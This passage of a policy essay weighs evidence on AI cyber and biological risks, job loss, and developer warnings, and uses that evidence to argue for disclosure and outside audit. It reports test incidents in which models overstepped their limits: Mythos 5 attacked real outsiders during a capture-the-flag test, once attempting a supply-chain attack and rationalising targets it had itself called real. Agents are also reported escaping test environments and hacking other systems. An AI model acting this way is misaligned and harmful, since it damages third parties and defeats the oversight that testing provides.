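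### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

Some of the year's incidents involved no criminals. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5 in a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network, with a live internet connection and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something that other people's systems rely on in order to reach those systems. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

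AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as it then did routinely, so this was not an escape. The failure was in what the model did once it was online. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation to find out why it behaved this way. In its written reasoning, the model frequently treated the targets as part of the exercise and gave invalid reasons for doing so. More worryingly, it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

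Other cases do look like escapes. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission is preparing to investigate the two companies.

These incidents were small. Unlike in the criminal campaigns, nobody intended any hacking, so the decisions that mattered were how to train the model and design the test, as would be expected if premise 3 is true. The July test was itself an act of state scrutiny, and it exposed outsiders to an attack they would not otherwise have faced. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

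### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model helps someone make such a weapon, so they use written questions, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless materials.

AI models can outscore experts on written questions about laboratory virology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) asked about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 43.8%.

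A novice may not know what to ask a model or which answer to trust, so a model's high test score does not establish uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices directly on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Some had language models and others had only the internet, and they worked for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

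Anthropic ran a planning exercise before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who used the model without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk, and the measured improvement was about two and a half times.

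The results look very different when people have to do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, conducted in a laboratory between June and August 2025. About half could use language models and the internet, while the control group had only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%).

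Success was so rare in the trial that a study of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the rate, so the result does not prove that models are useless to a novice. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated from the pooled data that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project had three independent stages and a model really raised the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.7.

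One reason people who do well on written tests do badly in the laboratory is that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully put it into words. An experienced technician notices that a culture looks wrong before any instrument confirms it, but a novice may not notice and so never ask the model for help. A written test also gives the candidate the problem and ends when the candidate answers, whereas an undetected early mistake in a laboratory can spoil weeks of later work.

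The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s failed, and it killed people with a nerve agent instead. The anthrax letters of 2001, however, killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that an experienced microbiologist at an army laboratory had sent them. Skill and access seem to explain the difference. This suggests that a model might matter most to people who already have some training, an effect that trials with novices cannot measure.

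Someone who uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon must also obtain the pathogen. Controls on dangerous pathogens and screening of DNA orders have gaps, but they work however good the model's advice is. They are a reason to expect the physical danger to grow more slowly than models' test scores.

The laboratory trial's main weakness as evidence about the present is its age. Its participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. In cyber security, AISI reported a model that could sometimes finish a simulated attack on a weak network, and eight months later it reported models that always finished one on a much stronger network. Biology need not follow that pattern, because a better model does not itself improve its user's manual skill. But better models could coach a novice more closely, for instance by examining photographs of each stage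 of the work, and a result from 2025 is a poor guide to how much that would help.

### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Three leading developers strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. In May, Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 that block dangerous biological requests and tightened security against theft of the model's weights. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such dangers, and added protections.

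All three acted as a precaution. Their safeguards do not prove that the models could produce a weapon, but the lack of proof is not a reason to dismiss the safeguards. A developer that waited for proof would have to run a long laboratory trial for every new model, and would probably have released the next one before the results came in.

The models' safeguards may not be adequate. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, about 90% of the participants who answered reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite the safeguards. They were volunteers working on problems set by researchers, and a malicious user who makes more explicit requests may well meet firmer refusals. Only an outsider with access to the safeguards could determine how much firmer those refusals would be.

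### How far up the ladder the evidence reaches

AI-enabled cyber attacks have caused harm, though the harm shown so far is well below the scale of a disaster. AI has also taken over a fairly well-protected simulated network without human help. The case for expecting a mass-scale cyber disaster still rests on reasoning. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a survey of the field for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese companies and European universities. They judge that criminal misuse and risks to critical systems already cause tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

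This evidence amply supports disclosure and outside audit, and it is a good reason to make the audit compulsory. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Because submission is voluntary, the system can miss the models that a government most wants to examine.

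The case for requiring approval before release is reasonable but narrower. An approval system needs results that a regulator can check, and a cyber range such as Zero Energy provides them. But delaying a release may not gain much time. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed the leading models by four to seven months in cyber skills. A short delay could prevent a lot of damage if defenders use those months to repair their systems. Otherwise, it mostly deprives them of a useful tool, and a foreign company may publish an equivalent model anyway.

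The evidence shows that AI models can answer expert questions about biological weapons and help novices plan. In the laboratory, it shows at most a modest benefit, and the models tested are now old. The claim that a model could bring about a mass-casualty biological attack is a reasoned expectation, less certain than the equivalent claim about cyber attacks. The evidence supports disclosure and outside audit here too, including new laboratory trials at public expense, because individual developers have little reason to pay for slow studies that would benefit everyone.

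Requiring government approval is harder to justify on present evidence, since there is no agreed test for when a model becomes dangerous in a novice's hands. The case for it is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because the company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an epidemic would be much harder to reverse than a data breach. A regulator could reasonably demand more evidence of safety before the weights are published than before an ordinary launch.

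The evidence on both cyber attacks and biological weapons shows dangers that are common to several companies' models and that state control would not remove. It therefore does not support excluding a developer from government work or compelling it to serve the state.

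## Forecasts of job loss and economic disruption as grounds for scrutiny

When an accounting firm buys an AI model and stops hiring trainees, no one commits a crime, the model does what its developer sold it to do, and the firm's clients may pay less. Mass job loss would result from many thousands of such decisions, by employers whose only dealing with the developer may be a monthly bill. A government that prevented these job losses would usually prevent the gains too, whereas stopping a cyberattack would destroy nothing of value.

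### The forecasts

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The five years end in May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

Amodei's emphasis has since shifted several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. But a firm whose accountants become ten times as productive will need fewer of them unless its clients want ten times as much accounting. By June he was gloomier again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees a "decent possibility" of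 significant and enduring job loss, which may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly.

However, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year. He pointed out that there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task.

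People outside the companies tend to give later dates, though for a different event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

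Job losses could come well before or well after the dates forecast for this milestone. An employer can do without a trainee long before a model outperforms the best professionals, and a system that outperforms them would still replace few workers if it cost five times as much as a worker.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Software development and customer service, for example, rank high.

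Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

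This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people; they did not dismiss more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work. This pattern suggests that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% as an effect of AI, and their caution is justified. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they adjust for the share of workers with degrees. Which figure is better depends on what that adjustment removes. It removes part of AI's own effect if AI is best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, but it corrects for a separate cause if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

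Timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT's release. About 13 points of their roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed the earlier boom. The other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 position, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2.2 points behind in the government's American Community Survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

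McCrory finds no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs consist largely of tasks that Claude automates, although he agrees that hiring of young people has slowed. The two findings are compatible because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not count towards any occupation's unemployment.

### The American economy in late 2026

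The national figures show no employment crisis. The labour-market figures below come from *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), and the productivity and output figures come from *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The older figures for labour's share come from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

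| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% in November | 4.5% a year earlier |
| Jobs on payrolls | Down 6,000 in November | Economists had expected a rise of more than 90,000 |
| Average hourly earnings | Up 3.0% over the year to November | Inflation near 4% |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | Up 2.4% over the year to the third quarter | Average of 2.2% a year since 1947 |
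| Output, nonfarm business | Up 2.6% over the year to the third quarter | Hours worked up 0.2% |
| Workers' share of that output | 52.7% in the third quarter | 63.9% in early 2000, 66.2% in late 1960 |

Payrolls can fall while unemployment stays low because, with an ageing workforce and lower immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the 6,000 drop as ordinary monthly noise and expects unemployment to fall further.

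Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. It is too early to credit AI with this, because the first estimate for the quarter was 3.6% and growth over the whole year was close to the long-run average.

The figure for workers' share of output is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits, a different measure, made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they are less than half. But most of the decline is older than generative AI. Phillips's series has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so generative AI can have caused at most the last few percentage points. It may have caused some of that drop without replacing any workers, for instance by raising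 the profits of the companies that sell chips and computing.

AI has therefore plausibly reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet say confidently by how much. The evidence does not show that AI has raised national unemployment, or how much of the recent fall in workers' share is due to AI.

### From disruption to scrutiny

One economic argument for scrutiny is that employers may automate faster than is good for society. An employer compares the price of a model with the wage it would otherwise pay, and mostly ignores the benefits the state will pay to workers it dismisses and the taxes they will no longer pay. In the United States, employers do face higher unemployment-insurance contributions after layoffs, but a firm that simply stops hiring pays nothing extra. A few developers decide when new capabilities reach all these employers, and can see better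 than any official how people use those capabilities. On this view, the state should examine what the developers know, and perhaps influence how fast they release new capabilities.

Job loss fits premise 2, that markets fail to prevent the harm, less well than an engineered epidemic does. When a machine makes a worker's skill less valuable, the worker's loss is often a gain to customers or shareholders, and the state can in principle tax some of that gain to compensate the worker. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026), drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, makes the narrower claim that a government has reason to steer or stagger a technology's rollout when the disruption is large and the government's means of redistribution are imperfect.

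Premise 3, that the harm depends on the developer's decisions and terms, is also weaker here. A developer can forbid customers to build weapons, but it could hardly forbid them to draft contracts with fewer lawyers. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that "companies have a choice" between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources. That choice is mainly the employer's. The developer has some influence because it can design products to assist a person or to work alone, but customers who want products that work alone can probably buy them from a rival.

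### Tractors, spreadsheets and the safety net

Governments did not inspect tractor makers to protect farm workers, or software companies to protect bookkeepers. Nebraska did test tractors from 1920, but to check the makers' claims about power. An inspector at a tractor factory would have learned almost nothing about where farm labourers would go next. Taxes, schools and social insurance could help those labourers without anyone having to prove which machine had displaced them.

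This reply is strong, but it depends on the help working. According to Anthropic's framework, the evidence that it does is uneven. Extended unemployment benefits in the last two recessions helped families keep spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work. Studies of traditional government retraining give mixed results, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job, did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany.

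Aid for people who lose their jobs has often been designed better than it has been delivered. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that were overwhelmed in the pandemic and took months to start paying emergency extensions. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, cited the aid for workers displaced by the North American trade agreement as a model, but then conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. Edwards, an economist whom Platformer interviewed, thinks the country knows which tools would work but is woefully unprepared for mass unemployment.

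The existing safety net also misses the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Graduates who cannot find a first job usually lack the work record needed to claim unemployment insurance, and tax credits for firms that retain staff, another of Anthropic's proposals, would not help them either. These faults are serious, but the obvious remedy is to change the benefit rules, since inspecting developers would not get these graduates jobs.

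### Speed, concentration and dependence

Speed is the best reason to doubt that AI will affect jobs as the tractor did. Farming's share of American workers fell from roughly a third in 1910 to less than a tenth in 1960, or about half a percentage point a year, and most of those who left found other work. Even the mildest version of Amodei's 2025 forecast has unemployment rising by more than a percentage point a year for five years. Farmers' children could train for other work before starting their careers, but a 45-year-old paralegal who loses a job next year would have to retrain mid-career. The prospect of rapid job loss strengthens the case for early warning and for benefits that expand automatically. It strengthens the case for slowing AI only if the loss is actually rapid, which national figures do not show so far.

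The concentration of gains is mainly a reason to change taxes. As Anthropic's framework points out, the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from wages to profits shrinks revenue just as more people need support. If the rates were 30% and 15%, moving a tenth of national income from wages to profits would reduce revenue by 1.5% of national income a year. The framework mentions a capital gains tax rise or a levy on AI use as possible responses. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had spoken of AI companies "giving back something to the public". A levy on use would require the tax authorities to audit developers' records, but a higher tax on capital gains would need no new access to them.

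Lost income may not be the only harm from mass unemployment. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that a basic income leaves people without their main source of bargaining power, which is that others need their work. If so, social insurance could support people financially and still leave most citizens with less power. This is a good reason to care who owns and governs the technology, though it depends on a forecast that most people will lose their jobs.

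Dependence on a few AI firms creates a risk that tractors and spreadsheets posed to a lesser degree. A farmer could keep driving a tractor after its maker went bankrupt, but an insurer that has replaced its claims staff with a model running on a developer's servers might have to stop processing claims if the developer failed, suffered a long outage or lost its own suppliers. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic make such a loss of suppliers plausible.

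### Three possible conclusions

A duty to share usage data has the best support. It would require developers to give statisticians totals, without customers' conversations, showing how much people use models for each kind of task, in which industries, and whether the model assists a person or does the task alone. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can supply these figures, unlike the makers of spreadsheets sold on disk, who did not know what buyers did with them. In the best American study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed this information to distinguish automation from assistance. They took it from an index of Claude usage that Anthropic publishes voluntarily, so a central part of the study depends on one company's figures about one product.

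Anthropic itself supports reporting requirements for all AI labs and for firms that use AI. The reported data would miss models that employers run on their own machines, and heavy use of a model does not show that anyone lost a job. Statisticians would need to match the figures with payroll records. Still, reporting would cost little, belongs at the lowest level of scrutiny, and is worth requiring whether Amodei or McCrory turns out to be right.

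The case for supervising developers as firms too important to fail, somewhat as large banks are supervised, is weaker for now. It rests on dependence, so it would hold even if AI destroyed no jobs. It would be strong if many essential services relied on one developer and could not switch quickly. The leading models are close enough in ability that many customers could probably switch, unless they have built their systems around one supplier or the rivals lack spare computing capacity. A government could reasonably begin by asking developers and their largest customers what would happen in an outage, and decide whether to make supervision permanent once it has the answers.

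Government control over AI deployment to protect jobs has little support at present. Amodei proposes letting the government block models only over the risks of cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks, which leaves out job loss. Under its framework, Anthropic would support rules to manage the pace of displacement only if disruption reached the level it associates with about 10% unemployment, more than double the current American rate, and only if the rules applied equally to every firm.

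A fixed trigger of this kind would also be crude. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and passed 14% in 2020, neither time because of AI. It could also stay low while AI shut young people out of office work, if enough older workers were retiring. Anthropic recommends watching wages, participation in the workforce and labour's share of income as well, but it is just as hard to separate AI's effect on those figures from other causes. A government should at least see the gap among young workers spread to experienced ones, appear clearly in national data, and grow faster than benefits and retraining can handle before it restricts a useful product for everyone.

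## How much weight a company's own warnings deserve

Amodei's predictions about jobs are warnings about his own company's product, and critics often use such warnings against the developer. They reason that if a company says its product is as dangerous as a weapon, the state must treat the company as a weapons maker. Ben Thompson's case for state coercion relies on this kind of comparison, and the Takshashila Institution says developers invited it themselves.

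### Two ways to use a warning

One argument for scrutiny treats a developer's warning as evidence of danger, because the developer knows its models better than anyone else does. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to issue the same warning about a safe model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and expects its maker to issue a warning 90% of the time if it is. If the maker would also warn about a safe model 60% of the time, because warnings attract attention, a warning raises the official's estimate only to 27%. If the maker would warn about a safe model just 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 69%.

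In the other version, the company must answer for its words whether or not they are true. This is somewhat fair, since courts let people's own admissions count against them, and a company that calls its product dangerous can hardly object when an official asks how it knows. The question is worth asking even if the company exaggerated, because the state can learn from the answer either about a danger or that the claim was misleading.

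A company's warnings are not enough to justify coercion, because coercion is justified by the harm it prevents. Seizing a harmless model protects nobody, whatever its maker said about it. The proper response to a false warning is to penalise the falsehood, as securities regulators do when a company misleads its investors. Coercion based on warnings would also miss developers that keep quiet, even though their models can be just as good at hacking. And companies would soon stop giving warnings, so the state would lose information it has few other ways of getting.

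### What the developers have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also withdraw licences, and Altman wanted independent audits, according to a collection of company statements by AI Impacts (2023). He rejected a fixed-length pause, arguing that the tests a model must pass matter more than how long the pause lasts. That month OpenAI also suggested an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. In June it supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, a phrase that seems to leave out the products it was then selling.

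In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." He also criticised people who demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In June, he expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics. But in the same sentence he compared AI to the industrial revolution, a comparison that does not imply regulating AI as a weapon.

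Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, argues that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This is close to premise 3, and Amodei heads a company that the premise would expose to scrutiny. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and warned that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself.

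On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

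Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A lab that had reached the limit could keep training its model to complete tasks, making it more capable while barely changing its perplexity.

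These companies have asked for licences, audits and limits that bind every leading developer, so a government that uses their warnings to justify coercing one of them is quoting selectively.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Sceptics doubt that anyone should take the warnings at face value. A company that says its model can break into every major operating system is also telling customers that the model is extremely good with software. A company that says AI could replace half of junior office staff is also telling investors how large the market is.

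The third suspected motive is to burden rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or a few companies in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a burst of state legislation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

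Whether a rule protects established companies from competition depends on whom it binds. California's SB 53 applies only above a level of computation that almost no start-up can afford, so it burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals far more than newcomers. Altman's proposed licensing agency would be more likely to protect established companies, because they would already have licences, and the lawyers to obtain them, when a challenger neared the threshold and had to apply. A fixed ceiling on capability would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, he may be wrong about the effect of a particular law.

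Capture can also work through people. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). According to the minister's reply, McDonald (2026), officials had known since July and had agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford resigned as chair four days after the public announcement, though he stayed until November to allow a handover. This is a mild case because ARIA regulates nobody, but publicity led Clifford to resign when the private review had not.

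The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for reasons that do not depend on anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In their view, a model's high test score is therefore a poor measure of its power over the world. They would rely mostly on downstream protection, through stronger defences and institutions that recover quickly. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

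Events since then have supported part of this view. Britain's cyber security agency found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in late 2026, and AI has had no clear effect on national employment. But slow adoption by law-abiding firms is little reassurance about criminal gangs, which can try new tools without institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour gathering better evidence about AI's risks, so their argument is compatible with disclosure and audit and applies mainly against the higher steps.

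### Outsiders, resignations and costly warnings

One reply to the sceptics is that people with nothing to sell give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, said in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*).

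These people's warnings make it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger for commercial reasons. But the warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of these people have read the same papers and worked in the same few laboratories. If they share a mistaken assumption, more warnings from the same group will not correct it.

Another reply is that some warnings have cost the company business. Anthropic gave up immediate sales when it held back Mythos Preview. A company is less likely to give a false warning when doing so loses it money, so such a warning is stronger evidence.

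Anthropic's latest delay is less convincing support for its warnings. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). But the delay did not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors thought the delay would cost the company little, though it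 does not show that the delay was insincere.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

A company's record is a better guide than guesses about its motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

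| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
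| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
| Company leaders | Developments due in six months | Typically six to 18 months, by Todd's rule of thumb |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the ranking is rough. Todd also expected faster progress than most people and was partly judging his own work, although he was frank about his misses.

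Other assessments of the fast forecasts are less favorable. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, counts only one success among five settled forecasts, and the misses include predictions by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and grades them strictly by date. For example, it counts Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is a weaker claim but makes his original prediction look more premature than absurd.

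An official could therefore reasonably start preparing for the capabilities a developer predicts, while allowing up to three times as long for them to arrive. The record gives much less reason to trust developers' predictions of harm. Todd scored mainly predictions about capabilities and revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effect on output or employment by now were right. Few predictions of disaster have come due, and predicting test scores well does not make someone a good judge of whether a terrorist will succeed. The record also covers only eighteen months, when progress was fast, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well.

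### The acceleration of research at Anthropic

Some warnings concern facts that outsiders cannot observe. The clearest example is the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems with little human help, leaving governments less time to respond to each new capability. A developer has a commercial reason to make the claim, and it holds most of the evidence.

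Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine its internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

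The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

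Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If both central figures are right, AI gave Anthropic almost nine extra months of progress, measured at the old pace, in one year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

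Readers cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where it had relied on redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

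The finding still deserves considerable weight, for two reasons. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's public account had also been more reassuring than METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible, though it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

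If Anthropic were exaggerating danger to impress investors, as the sceptics suggest, it should have rounded 1.97 up. But it had a different interest here, because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and crossing it has consequences for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A developer may therefore be tempted to overstate future dangers while understating those already present, so officials should discount its reassurances as well as its warnings.

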